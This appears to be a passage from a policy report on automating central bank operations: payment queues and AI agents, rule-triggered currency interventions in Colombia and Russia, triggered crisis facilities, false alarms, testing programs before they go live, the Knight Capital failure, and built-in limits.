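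Delays can also build up over a day. Suppose every bank's program sends out 90 percent of what the bank received in the previous hour and keeps the rest as a buffer. If payments start at €100 billion an hour, they fall to €90 billion in the next hour and €53 billion after six hours. Each program holds back only a small share, but this reduces the payments that other banks receive. In practice, banks have different customers and balances, so their programs would not usually all hold back at once. They would be more likely to do so after a shared shock, such as an outage that stopped a large bank's payments to all the others.

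There seems to be no published evidence of synchronised behaviour among AI agents in a working payment system. Aldasoro and Desai list it as a risk but tested one agent at a time, and they call for simulations with many agents before any system-wide use. The theoretical case comes from Danielsson and Uthemann (2024). In their model, AI worsens liquidity shortages because firms use the same data, act faster and gain more from an action when others take it too. The last condition holds for payments when reserves are so tight that a bank cannot pay until others have paid it. It does not hold in the two-bank example, where a bank gains from waiting only if the other pays.

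*Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, reports the closest experiment, in which AI investors decided whether to withdraw from an investment fund when others might do the same. Programs that used a form of reinforcement learning behaved very similarly. When the fund's investment could default, they withdrew too often, even when staying would have paid more, because a few bad outcomes had a large effect on what they learned. Language models did better in this case. But when the best choice depended on what other investors would do, models with identical prompts formed different expectations, so some withdrew while others stayed.

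Sharing a language model does not by itself make banks act in unison, but it may do so when they ask a narrower kind of question. In the o3 experiments, the simplest prompt mentioned no other banks, and ten separate sessions all delayed the small payments. Banks that ask a shared model only about their own balance and queue could therefore get the same cautious advice, while banks that also ask it to guess what others will do might get varied and less predictable advice. Programs trained by trial and error might become too cautious if incoming payments failed to arrive on a few days of training. These are inferences, because neither study had several AI-run banks paying one another.

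A central bank can reduce the risk without controlling the banks' software. It can require banks to send a set share of their payments by midday, or make credit during the day cheaper so that banks save less by waiting. It can also let banks mark a queued payment to settle only when incoming payments cover it. In the three-bank example, A could then submit its payment of 10 immediately and keep its 2 for something urgent, and the algorithm would settle all three payments. This works only if the banks' programs use the option, so a central bank might check that they do before letting them connect.

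## Market interventions triggered by a rule

A queue algorithm settles payments that banks have already ordered, but a central bank intervening in a market must first decide whether to trade and then how to carry out the trade. Software can handle either step without the other. A trading desk may decide to sell €500 million of foreign currency and let an algorithm execute the sale, or a published rule may trigger a sale that staff carry out. Automated execution is routine in currency markets, but automatic decisions to intervene are much rarer. The best evidence on them comes from Colombia and Russia, whose central banks followed published rules for years.

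### Executing an order the desk has decided on

An execution algorithm splits a large order into small ones and sends them to the market over time. If a desk wants to sell $60 million for yen within an hour, the simplest algorithm sells about $1 million a minute, usually with some random variation so that other traders do not spot the pattern. Others trade a fixed share of the market's turnover, or speed up and slow down as conditions change. The BIS's *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), by a study group of central bankers, estimates that such algorithms handled 10 to 20 percent of spot currency trading in 2019, or $200 billion to $400 billion a day.

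The report describes a "trilemma" that no algorithm can eliminate. Selling fast pushes the price down, selling slowly leaves the seller exposed to other price movements, and holding out for a good price may leave part of the order unsold. The right balance depends on why the central bank is trading. A manager of foreign reserves wants to avoid moving the price, whereas a desk intervening to move it may want other traders to notice.

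Five of the 15 central banks in the BIS survey used execution algorithms. One used them for almost 90 percent of its currency trading, two for between 25 and 30 percent, and two for less than 10 percent. All five had people watching the execution, and most set limits, mainly on price. Central banks also avoided using the algorithms outside their main trading hours. Machine learning had limited use in the market at the time, mostly for setting an algorithm's parameters before it traded.

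The main danger for the market is a feedback loop. A selling algorithm set to make up 10 percent of turnover sells $10 million a minute when the market trades $100 million a minute. If prices start to crash and turnover jumps to $500 million, it sells $50 million a minute and adds to the crash. An algorithm with a fixed timetable does not speed up, but its usual pace may be too fast once buyers have disappeared. The spot currency market has no market-wide circuit breaker, so each user needs its own price limits and kill switch (a control that stops the algorithm at once). The BIS found no sign of feedback loops in March 2020, when the volatility of most currencies more than quadrupled, although traders said that even this did not trigger most of the built-in controls.

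### Colombia's options

Colombia's central bank let the peso float in 1999 and soon adopted a rule to dampen sharp swings in the exchange rate. From 2002, the rule applied to swings in both directions. According to *Effective Sterilized Foreign Exchange Intervention* (Kuersteiner, Phillips and Villamizar-Villegas, 2016), the bank compared each day's average exchange rate with the average of the previous 20 days. If the two differed by more than a threshold, usually 4 percent, it auctioned options the next morning, normally for $180 million.

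For example, if the 20-day average is 2,000 pesos per dollar, the thresholds are 1,920 and 2,080. If the peso strengthens and the day's average is 1,915, the central bank auctions the right to sell it dollars. If the peso instead weakens past 2,080, the bank auctions the right to buy dollars from it. The buyers can use their options for a month, but only on days when the rate is still beyond the threshold. The bank holds no further auction until they have used the options or the month is over.

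The rule determined when Colombia's central bank offered to trade and how much, but traders paid for the option to trade and chose whether and when to use it. In one auction, investors bid for $551 million of options, and the bank sold $180 million at a premium of 4 pesos per dollar, according to Central Banking's *Colombian central bank enters market again*. Between December 2001 and February 2012, the exchange rate met the condition 231 times and the bank held 38 auctions. It bought $2.37 billion through the options and sold $2.33 billion.

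The effect of an intervention is usually difficult to measure because central banks intervene when exchange rates are already behaving unusually. Kuersteiner and colleagues got around this problem by comparing days on which the rate barely crossed the threshold with days on which it barely missed. A day with a deviation of 4.1 percent is much like one with 3.9 percent, except that an auction follows it. Traders could not be sure whether there would be an auction until the market closed at 1 pm, because the rule used the average of the whole day's trades.

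When the bank auctioned the right to sell it dollars, the peso weakened by about 0.8 percent that day, as the bank intended. The effect peaked at about 2 percent a week later and disappeared within two to three weeks. This response was large given that the options averaged $116 million, about half a percent of a month's trading. Auctions of the right to buy dollars from the bank should have strengthened the peso, but it weakened by 0.3 percent at first, and its later gains were too uncertain to support a conclusion. In the published version of the study, Kuersteiner and colleagues conclude that restrictions on moving capital across the border made the interventions more powerful, though the interventions had some effect even without those restrictions.

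These figures compare an auction now with an auction slightly later. When a day barely missed the threshold, an auction often followed within a couple of weeks, so the study cannot show what would have happened without the rule.

Traders seem to have allowed for some chance of an auction in advance, because the peso strengthened slightly once it was clear that the rate had just missed the threshold for dollar purchases. But Kuersteiner and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had pushed the rate past the threshold, which would have made days just beyond it more common than days just short of it. The design probably helped prevent this, since a trader would have had to shift the average of a whole day's trades, typically worth $715 million, and then bid against everyone else for $180 million of options.

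The central bank changed the rule's threshold to 2 percent in December 2005 and to 5 percent in October 2008, and its board suspended the rule twice, the second time for two years. Both times, the board wanted to avoid selling dollars while the peso was gaining value. The 20-day average did not capture this longer rise, so a brief fall in the peso could have triggered a sale that added to it. The bank dropped the rule in 2012 and switched to discretionary daily interventions. Keefe and Rengifo (2014) argue that the bank abandoned the rule too early and that previous research had underestimated how well the options reduced volatility.

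### Russia's moving band

Russia's rule involved much larger sums. The Bank of Russia kept the price of a basket of dollars and euros within a band. It did nothing while the price was near the middle, bought or sold currency as the price approached either edge, and at the edge traded as much as needed to hold it there. In February 2009 the bank added a rule that moved the whole band automatically as its interventions accumulated. The band was then 2 rubles wide, and the bank gradually widened it.

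In August 2014 the band ran from 35.40 to 44.40 rubles and moved by 5 kopecks (0.05 rubles) for every $350 million of intervention, according to the Gaidar Institute's *Central Bank eases its grip on the national currency* (2014). At that rate, the bank had to sell $7 billion before the upper edge rose by one ruble. Earlier in the year, during the turmoil over Ukraine, each 5-kopeck move had required $1.5 billion, The Moscow Times (2014) reported, so a one-ruble rise would have taken $30 billion. The rule was automatic, but officials changed its most important number, the amount of intervention needed to move the band, several times within a year.

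By October 31 the upper edge had reached 48.55 rubles, according to the Bank of Russia's *Parameters of FX Policy Mechanism to 5 November 2014*. That is 4.15 rubles higher than in August, or 83 steps of 5 kopecks. At $350 million a step, the bank must have sold about $29 billion in less than eleven weeks.

If the bank wanted the ruble to fall gradually, the rule achieved that. But it also let speculators predict what would happen next. As long as the ruble was under pressure, the bank sold dollars at the edge of the band, and those sales then raised the edge. Traders who bought dollars from the bank could expect to sell them at a higher price within days, with little risk that the edge would soon move back.

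On November 5 the bank limited its sales to $350 million a day. It said ending unlimited intervention would reduce the incentive for "speculative strategies" against the ruble, according to Central Banking's *Bank of Russia caps daily forex interventions*. It would also trade only if the basket stayed at or beyond the edge of the band for a whole session, according to the Gaidar Institute's *A Switchover to a Floating Exchange Rate* (2014). Two days later, with the ruble at record lows, the bank said it was ready to step up its interventions at any time, bne IntelliNews's *Ruble bounces after Russia's central bank says stands ready to intervene* (2014) reported. On November 10 it abolished the band and its regular interventions, two months ahead of schedule, according to TASS's *Russian regulator abandons trading band limits, regular interventions* (2014).

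Reuters' *Russia allows full rouble flotation ahead of plan* reports that the ruble steadied on the day the band ended. It fell much further in December, so speculation against the rule can only have been part of the problem. Falling oil prices and Western sanctions were also hurting the ruble, and no study comparable to the one on Colombia separates these causes. Speculators found the Russian rule more attractive than Colombia's, probably because Russia's central bank promised to defend a price and announced how it would retreat, while Colombia's offered a small amount and promised no particular exchange rate.

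### The argument from speed

In both countries the rules governed interventions in fairly ordinary markets. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, want central banks to automate part of their response to a crisis through triggered facilities, which could lend or buy assets. Their argument has five steps:

1. In a crisis, investors who sell first get the best prices, and those who sell last may go bankrupt. Each therefore has a reason to run before the others.
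2. AI can analyse a shock and sell faster than people can. A run that once took days or weeks could be over in minutes or hours.
3. A central bank that decides case by case may not have finished its first meeting by then.
4. Private firms' AI systems will take the expected response into account. If the central bank looks slow or unprepared, they will run in cases where they would otherwise have stayed.
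5. A facility that opens automatically limits how far prices can fall. If investors know this in advance, they gain little by running, and the run may never start.

Their model supports some of these steps. Each investor either runs or stays. The financial system has a resilience θ between 0 and 1, and it fails if the share of investors who run reaches θ. An investor who runs gets nothing, while one who stays pays *c* and, if the system survives, receives *b*. Nobody knows θ exactly, and a borderline investor considers every possible share of runners equally likely. For that investor, the chance of survival is therefore θ, and staying is worth θ*b* − *c*, which is zero when θ = *c*/*b*. If resilience is any lower, investors run and the system fails.

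To this Danielsson and Uthemann add a difference in speed. People who try to run succeed only with probability *p*, because they may be too late, while AI systems always succeed. If a share μ of investors use AI, the system fails whenever its resilience is below

θ* = (*c*/*b*) · [(1 − μ)*p* + μ].

Suppose *c*/*b* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.6. Without AI, the critical level is 0.30. If half of investors use AI, it rises to 0.40. A system with a resilience of 0.35, which would have survived without AI, now fails.

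The model therefore derives greater fragility from an assumed advantage in speed. It does not include time, so the shift from runs that take days to runs that take minutes is a forecast rather than a result of the model. The model also leaves out the central bank, so the benefit of a triggered facility rests on a verbal argument that AI systems will not coordinate on strategies that are profitable only if prices fall further than the central bank allows.

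If the central bank in the example promises a facility that will absorb the sales of another 10 percent of investors, the critical level of resilience drops from 0.40 to 0.30, the level it would have if nobody used AI. The system with a resilience of 0.35 then survives, and the central bank may not have to lend anything because well-informed investors have no reason to run. But this works only if investors believe the facility will open and is large enough. In Russia, investors knew exactly what the central bank would do and still sold rubles.

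In the same paper, Danielsson and Uthemann warn that AI systems may learn to anticipate circuit breakers and get around them by trading across several markets. This weakens the case for a triggered facility, because such systems could presumably learn to exploit it too, since both follow published rules.

In their 2025 brief, Danielsson and Uthemann describe two versions of such a facility and expect central banks to need both. The simpler one gives banks, and perhaps large non-bank firms, automatic access to cash or securities when market indicators reach set levels. In the more ambitious version, the central bank's own AI queries private firms' AI systems about how they would react to various interventions, then carries out the best one, either automatically or while a person watches. This version would put a learned model in charge during a crisis, which is when Danielsson and Uthemann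 say AI is least reliable.

Project Pine's contracts could open a facility in seconds, so speed is the easier problem. It is harder to tell whether a central bank can write down in advance when to open a facility and what it should do.

### How fast officials acted in 2022

The Bank of England's purchases of government bonds (gilts) in 2022 are a useful comparison because officials made every decision. On Friday, September 23, the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and gilt prices fell sharply. Many pension funds had invested in long-dated gilts with borrowed money. As prices fell, they had to find more collateral or sell gilts, and their sales pushed prices down further. On Tuesday evening, fund managers warned the Bank that many of the investment funds involved were close to failing. On Wednesday, the Bank announced that it would buy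 up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day until October 14.

The yield on 30-year gilts fell by about a percentage point that day, although the Bank bought only about £1 billion. This supports the idea that much of an intervention's effect comes from a believable promise to buy. The Bank later raised the daily limit and added inflation-linked gilts, but it bought only £19.3 billion in total, compared with the £65 billion its original limits would have allowed. By mid-January it had sold all the gilts it had bought.

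Officials needed five days, including a weekend, and acted just in time. They would have been far too late for a run that lasted an hour. A trigger would probably have fired sooner. Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the four-day rise in 30-year yields was more than twice as large as any other since 2000. If the Bank had set a trigger at the previous record, it might have gained a day or two.

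But an earlier purchase would have helped only if the Bank had bought the right bonds on the right terms. Officials chose long-dated gilts because pension funds were selling those. They rejected offers they considered too expensive, and they kept to the end date so that the funds would use the time to reduce their borrowing. They also had to explain why a central bank that was raising interest rates, and about to start selling gilts, was buying them. A rule could have included the end date and a pricing formula, but whoever wrote it would have had to guess which market would need support.

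The Bank has since prepared more of the response in advance. In January 2025 it began taking applications for a facility that lends to pension funds, insurers and similar firms against gilts. The terms are ready and firms can sign up beforehand, so much of the design work is done before a crisis. Officials still judge whether there is a crisis and decide when to open the facility.

### Objections and replies

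Investors who expect a rescue may take more risk, a problem economists call moral hazard. A fund whose holdings are ten times its own money loses all of that money if prices fall by 10 percent. If everyone knows that the central bank will stop the fall at 5 percent, holdings of twenty times the fund's money may seem reasonable. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest setting collateral requirements and haircuts beforehand, which protects the central bank from losses but does less to restrain the fund. Charging a high interest rate and lending only to funds that keep their borrowing below a limit would address the risk-taking more directly. Leaving the decision to officials does not eliminate moral hazard, since investors who saw the Bank of England intervene in 2022 may expect it to do so again.

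Traders may also try to trigger the intervention themselves. Suppose the central bank will buy bonds once their price has dropped 10 percent, and a fund holds £1 billion of them when the price is down 9.8 percent. The fund sells £50 million of bonds at 1 percent below the market price, which costs it £0.5 million and pushes the total drop past 10 percent. If the central bank's purchases then raise the price by 3 percent, the fund gains £28.5 million on the bonds it kept.

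Colombia's experience suggests that a central bank can discourage traders from manipulating the trigger by using a long average, trading small amounts and making traders pay for access. But a crisis facility needs to act quickly and in large amounts. Colombia's rule took effect the morning after the market closed, so the lack of manipulation there is weak evidence that a trigger that reacts within minutes would be hard to manipulate. Lending against collateral is harder to exploit than buying assets, because the borrower has to repay the loan and still bears any fall in the collateral's price.

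Central banks traditionally prefer to decide case by case, partly because a rule based on falling prices can't distinguish a panic from a sensible response to bad news. An override would let officials block an automatic lending facility when prices ought to fall, but investors who fear that officials may use the override still have a reason to run. One compromise is to let a modest facility open automatically for a day and require officials to approve anything larger or longer. Investors could count on the first day's lending, and officials would have some time to find out why prices were falling.

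The Gaidar Institute's *The Option of Unexpected Interventions by the Central Bank of Russia* (2014) argued that market participants would be more prudent if the central bank could intervene without warning. This is a good argument about speculators betting against a currency, since a sudden intervention can cost them money. It is less convincing for a sound firm deciding whether to pull its money out, because uncertainty about the central bank gives it another reason to leave.

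An automatic purchase also raises the question of who authorised it, because buying assets puts public money at risk and benefits whoever owns them. A government or parliament can approve the formula in advance, perhaps after more debate than an emergency allows. When the British Treasury agreed in 2022 to cover any losses on the Bank of England's purchases, it knew the circumstances and roughly what the Bank intended to buy. A triggered facility would need the same guarantee before anyone knew either, and a government would be wise to cap the amount. A mandate is easier to justify for short loans against good collateral, which resemble what standing facilities already do.

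### False alarms

Crises are rare, so most alarms from even an accurate trigger will usually be false. Suppose a central bank tests market conditions once a day, 250 days a year, and the test wrongly signals a crisis on 1 percent of ordinary days. It will produce about 2.5 false alarms a year, or 25 in ten years. Suppose also that a real crisis comes once in ten years and the test detects it 90 percent of the time. That adds an average of 0.9 correct alarms in ten years, so only about 3 percent of all alarms (0.9 of 25.9) are correct.

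For half of the alarms to be real, the central bank would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to about 0.036 percent, or one ordinary day in 2,800. That is more than eleven years of trading days, so a decade of data without a false alarm would not prove that the rate was low enough.

Requiring two indicators to agree works very well if their errors are unrelated, but in markets they seldom are. The same jump in volatility that distorts a bond price can also distort the cost of overnight loans. In the table, each indicator alone has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and detects 90 percent of crises. Requiring both to agree lowers detection to 81 percent.

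| Condition for opening the facility | False alarms in ten years | Real alarms in ten years | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator signals a crisis | 25 | 0.9 | 3% |
| Both signal a crisis, and their errors are unrelated | 0.25 | 0.81 | 76% |
| Both signal a crisis, and the second repeats 30% of the first one's false alarms | 7.5 | 0.81 | 10% |

A trigger can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. With one indicator, the central bank gets about 28 false alarms for every crisis it detects, so the facility is worthwhile if it does more than 28 times as much good in a crisis as it does harm in a false alarm. If the facility offers expensive loans against good collateral, a false alarm may do almost no harm because nobody borrows. If it buys £5 billion of bonds, the central bank has moved a market, taken on risk and sent investors an unintended message. After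 repeated false alarms, investors could also start to ignore the facility, or to panic whenever it opens.

Colombia's rule was triggered on nearly one trading day in ten. This caused little trouble because the central bank never presented a trigger as a sign of a crisis. Each auction was small, and the stated aim was to dampen volatility, so any sharp move was by definition a correct trigger. A central bank that wants to automate interventions can learn more from a rule triggered this often than from a rare emergency, but mostly about modest interventions.

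### The pound on October 7, 2016

Even an accurate price can trigger an unwarranted intervention. Shortly after midnight in London on October 7, 2016, the pound fell about 9 percent against the dollar within minutes, from about $1.26, and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The published low was about $1.15 or about $1.18, depending on the data provider.

Suppose the central bank had promised to support the pound after a fall of 8 percent. One provider's data put the fall at about 9 percent, enough to trigger the purchases, while another's put it at about 6 percent. If the trigger had fired, the bank would have begun buying pounds in a market that was already recovering. Its staff would then have had to explain in the middle of the night whether Britain, which normally lets the pound float, had started to defend it.

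The BIS notes that such flash events in currency markets usually have several causes, including clusters of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price reaches a set level, and less experienced staff on duty outside a currency's main trading hours. It also sees signs that some execution algorithms helped the pound recover, because they kept buying on schedule when many market-making programs had stopped quoting prices. An algorithm selling pounds on the same kind of schedule would have made the fall worse unless a price limit had stopped it.

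Central banks could limit a trigger to main trading hours, as they do with their execution algorithms, but a real crisis may also start at night. They could instead base the trigger on an average price. Even if the pound had spent ten minutes of an hour at $1.19 and the rest at $1.26, its hourly average would have been less than 1 percent below its starting point, and the trigger would not have fired. But averaging also delays the response to a lasting fall. If the pound had dropped by 10 percent and stayed there, its hourly average would have taken 48 minutes to fall by 8 percent, and the kind of run that Danielsson and Uthemann expect could be over by then.

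## Testing and limits before a system goes live

A central bank considering a trigger to support the pound could replay the flash crash of October 7, 2016, to see whether the trigger would have fired. The replay would not show how traders would have behaved if they had known about the trigger. Other tests also have gaps, so a central bank needs several, along with limits on the system to contain the errors that all the tests miss.

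### Six tests in order

The table lists tests for an example program that sets the size of the daily lending operation when reserves are scarce. The tests start with the cheapest, and the program must pass each one before moving to the next. The pass conditions are examples. A central bank should write down its own before each test starts, because people who have worked on a system for a year will find reasons to accept a near miss.

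| Test | What it can find | What it cannot find | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Errors in a single calculation | Faulty data, or parts that work alone but not together | Every case gives the right answer, including zero, negative and missing values |
| Replay of past days | Poor forecasts, trouble on tax dates and holidays | Changes in how banks behave | Over 750 past days, errors are no larger than the staff's, on ordinary days and on tax dates |
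| Simulation with participants who adapt | Ways to exploit the rule, feedback loops | Behaviour that the designers left out | The overnight rate stays within 0.1 percentage points of the target on 99 percent of days, and no participant gains more than a set amount by gaming the rule |
| Shadow running | Late, missing or wrongly labelled live data | The market's reaction, since no bank receives the program's offers | 250 business days without a serious error, and an explanation for every gap of more than €0.5 billion between program and staff |
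| Small live trial | Faults in sending and settling real orders | Effects that appear only with large amounts | 60 operations settle correctly and match the central bank's records the same day |
| Gradual increase of limits | Effects on interest rates that grow with size | Rare events | 60 operations at each level, including a tax date, move the overnight rate no more than predicted |

Unit tests check one function at a time. Project Pine's team wrote them for functions such as the one that repays a loan, and new code had to pass them before a colleague reviewed it. The BIS says that testing a high percentage of the code was not a focus of the project. That is reasonable for a prototype but not for software that lends real money. Even complete unit tests miss some errors. A correct formula for sizing an operation would pass its tests but still give the wrong size if the live data feed later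 showed a tax drain as an inflow.

In a replay, the program should receive only the figures that staff had on the morning being replayed. Statisticians revise many figures afterwards, and a program tested on revised figures will look better than it is. Replay is a fair test of a tax forecast, since a new formula at the central bank does not change how companies pay their taxes, but it is a poor test of anything that depends on how banks respond to the program.

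During shadow running, the program works on live data while people still make the decisions. Staff should record their own decision before they see the program's, because otherwise they may copy it. When the two differ, the central bank should compare both with the reserves that banks turned out to need, because the staff may be wrong. A year without serious errors is only limited evidence that the program is reliable. A program with a 1.2 percent chance of a serious error each working day, or three a year on average, would still have about a 5 percent chance of making none in a year of 250 working days.

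In the live trial, the program might decide €0.2 billion of each operation, with staff deciding the rest. The central bank could then raise the program's limit in steps to €0.5 billion, €1 billion, €2 billion and €5 billion. With one operation each working day and 60 operations at each level, the trial would take about 14 months, on top of the year of shadow running. A system that can do little harm, such as India's sweep, hardly needs that long. A triggered facility for crises has more need of a long trial, but the central bank can't run one because the facility may not open for ten years. The central bank can rehearse with token loans but will have little real experience to go on.

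The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms in Europe to test trading algorithms away from their live systems and to set limits before first use. Once a year, the firms must check that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months. Doubling recent volume would be a weak test for a central bank's crisis lending, because the Bank of England's rules allow a six-month auction about twelve times as large as its recent average.

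The regulation exempts an algorithm from testing if people carry out its orders by hand. Central banks should not copy this exemption, because staff may follow a program's advice every time.

### Why replay is not enough

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy can fail to hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. The Lucas critique, as this argument is known, applies to automation. Records of past auctions show how banks bid when people made the decisions. Once banks know that a rule decides, they will take the rule into account when they bid.

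Suppose five banks each want to borrow €1 billion for a week, and the most they would pay is 3.30, 3.25, 3.20, 3.15 and 3.10 percent. The central bank fills the highest bids first, and each winner pays the rate it bid. Staff have been using their judgement to set the total at between €2 billion and €5 billion, so no bank can tell how low a bid will succeed. Assume each bank bids the most it would pay. On a day when staff lent €4 billion, the lowest successful bid (the cut-off) was 3.15 percent, and the winners paid 3.225 percent on average.

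A new program calculates the total with a published formula. It also lends an extra €1 billion the next day if the highest bid is at least 10 basis points above the cut-off, because a bank that bids that high is probably short of cash. In a replay of the same day, the program lends €4 billion, finds a gap of 15 basis points and adds the extra billion, as its designers intended.

When the program goes live, banks can work out that it will lend €4 billion. After a few weeks they also learn that 3.11 percent is enough to beat the fifth bank, so the other four all bid 3.11. The central bank earns about €89,000 less on the week's loans, which hardly matters. But the gap between the highest bid and the cut-off falls to zero, so the program does not add the extra billion, even if one of the four needs money badly enough to pay 3.60 percent. A bank can also make the program lend more when no bank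 is short of money. If it wants cheaper money tomorrow, it can bid 3.21 percent today, at an extra cost of about €19,000.

A replay can't reveal any of this, because the recorded bids stay the same whatever the program does. A simulation might, if the simulated banks learn by trial and error, as the two in Castro and colleagues' payment experiments did. Project Pine's simulated banks, which did not learn, would probably have gone on bidding as before. But simulated banks that learn can only try what their designers allow. If they can't share information or trade with one another between auctions, the simulation won't reveal strategies that depend on doing so. A central bank could also pay a few former traders to try to beat the rule.

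If the simulation exposes a weakness, the central bank can change the auction. It could charge every winner the cut-off rate, as the Bank of England does, which discourages low bids. It would then have to run the simulation again, since banks would adapt to the new design too.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Testing offers little protection if the software that goes live differs from the version tested. This happened on August 1, 2012, at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

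The fault began in 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code in the system that sent orders to the market. In 2005 a programming change disabled the part of Power Peg that stopped it from trading once an order was complete, and nobody retested it. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on August 1. The new code reused a setting that had switched on Power Peg.

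Knight installed the code in stages, beginning on July 27 with a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. Events on August 1 then unfolded as follows:

- From about 8:01 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
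- At 9:30 the market opened. Seven servers handled customers' orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which kept trading after the orders were complete.
- Staff looked for the cause while the system stayed connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg there too.
- In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion that it did not own. These positions cost it more than $460 million.

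Knight lacked several simple controls. It did not compare the orders leaving the system with those entering it, which would have shown millions going out for 212 coming in. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop trading, and Knight's unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. Its main monitoring tool sent no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's price limit did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, such as these 212.

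The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. It also criticised Knight's earlier reviews, in which the firm had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked but had not considered what would happen if the order system itself failed. When it announced a $12 million penalty, the SEC (2013) said that Knight had also reacted too narrowly to earlier incidents. In October 2011, one of Knight's desks kept using test data after a weekend disaster recovery exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million on its automated quotes. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others could make similar mistakes. A central bank that runs replays and drills faces the same risk and should label test data so that its live systems reject it.

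### Limits to build in

An American rule adopted in 2010, which the SEC found Knight had broken, requires brokers to block orders that exceed set limits on capital, price or size, or that look like duplicates. The European regulation requires similar controls, as well as a throttle that disables a trading strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee switches it back on. National supervisors have applied the European rules unevenly, including those on testing and pre-trade controls. In February, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), issued guidance to make supervision more consistent. Most of these controls would also work at a central bank, though some need changes.

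Central banks should cap both the size of each operation and the daily total. If a fault sends a €4 billion operation six times, each one passes a per-operation cap of €5 billion, and banks receive €24 billion. A daily cap of €6 billion would block every operation after the first. A central bank can also limit the number of operations much more strictly than a trading firm can, because it carries out few of them. It could let the software launch one lending operation a day and require a person to launch a second.

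A central bank can set a program's limits by working backwards from the change in interest rates it can accept. Trading firms base their risk limits partly on their capital, but this makes little sense for a central bank, which creates the money it lends. In the earlier example of scarce reserves, a shortage of €1 billion raised the overnight rate by 0.4 percentage points. If the central bank can accept a rise of 0.1 percentage points, it might let the program's figure differ from the staff's by up to €0.25 billion without approval. This assumes that the effect is proportional to the shortage, which will not hold for large shortages.

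**Price bounds** set the lowest rate at which software may lend or the highest price it may pay for a bond. Knight's experience suggests applying them at the last step before the bank sends an order, so that they cover every order regardless of how it reached that step.

**Checking inputs against a second source** helps catch errors, including the faulty prices behind the oracle problem. The second source has to be independent, because two data vendors that copy their prices from the same exchange will repeat the same errors. The software should also reject data that are too old, since yesterday's price can look normal.

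With **separate rights to propose and to execute**, the program that calculates an operation cannot send it. A second, much simpler program sends the order if it is within the limits. People can test this program thoroughly because it does so little. It should also compare the orders it sends with those it received, a check that Knight Capital lacked.

**Expiry of permissions** means that software loses its permission to act after perhaps 90 days, or as soon as anyone changes its code, unless a person renews it. Knight's Power Peg software could still trade nine years after the firm had stopped using it, which an expiry date would have prevented. But a permission could lapse on a busy morning because somebody forgot to renew it, so staff need a warning several days ahead.

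Trading firms also have a protection that a central bank may lack. Under the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, trading venues must block orders with extreme prices or sizes, even if the firm's own controls have let them through. A central bank that lends through its own auction does not use a trading venue, so it would have to build this second check itself, for instance in the settlement system, with limits set by a different department.

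### What it costs to stop a reversed sign

In the earlier example, the forecast treated a tax drain of 10 billion as an inflow, so the program withdrew 6 billion when it should have lent 14 billion. Most limits that would have stopped this withdrawal also block some correct operations.

The table assumes that the central bank lent 3 the day before, that large payments make its operations jump on 20 days a year, and that it has good reason to withdraw reserves on 30 days. The second source is an estimate based on the tax calendar and last year's receipts. The difference between this estimate and the main forecast is usually small, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

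| Limit | Does it stop the withdrawal of 6? | Correct operations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 15 on each operation | No | Almost none |
| Change of no more than 8 from the day before | Yes, but it would also block the correct loan of 14 | About 20 a year |
| A person approves every withdrawal | Yes | 30 a year |
| Forecast within 3 of the second source | Yes | About 11 a year |
| Forecast within 5 of the second source | Yes | About one in five years |

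The second source stops the error with the least disruption. It predicts a drain of 9 while the faulty feed reports an inflow of 10, a difference of 19, which is well above even the looser tolerance of 5. That tolerance would miss a reversed sign on a day when tax payments were only 2, but the operation would then be wrong by only 4. The last two counts assume the differences are normally distributed. Real forecasts have more large misses than that, so the true counts would be higher, and a central bank should estimate them during shadow running.

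Eleven wrongly blocked operations a year, at 15 minutes each, take less than three hours of staff time, but staff who have found ten false alarms in a row may release the eleventh operation without checking it. The European regulation lets a firm override a block only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk department has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. This procedure works if blocks are rare, which is a good reason to prefer the looser tolerance.

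Blocking an order is also less safe for a central bank than for a trading firm. If Knight had stopped trading at 9:31, it would have avoided most of its loss. But blocking the withdrawal alone would only reduce the banks' end-of-day shortage from 20 to 14, and someone would still have to lend the 14 by another route before the day ends.

### What an AI agent adds

Many AI agents can give different answers to the same question on different days, but the tests described so far assume that a program's answers stay the same. A group of risk managers from seven central banks in the Americas warns in the BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025) that generative AI may respond inconsistently even to similar inputs. The group says a central bank might prohibit the use of such tools in critical processes until they are well calibrated.

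Staff have to run each case many times to test an agent. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one run out of a hundred, there is a 90 percent chance that the mistake won't appear in ten runs. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, so replaying a year of 250 business days that many times would take 75,000 runs. This may be affordable for short tasks, but people could not read all the results, so ordinary software would have to check most of them.

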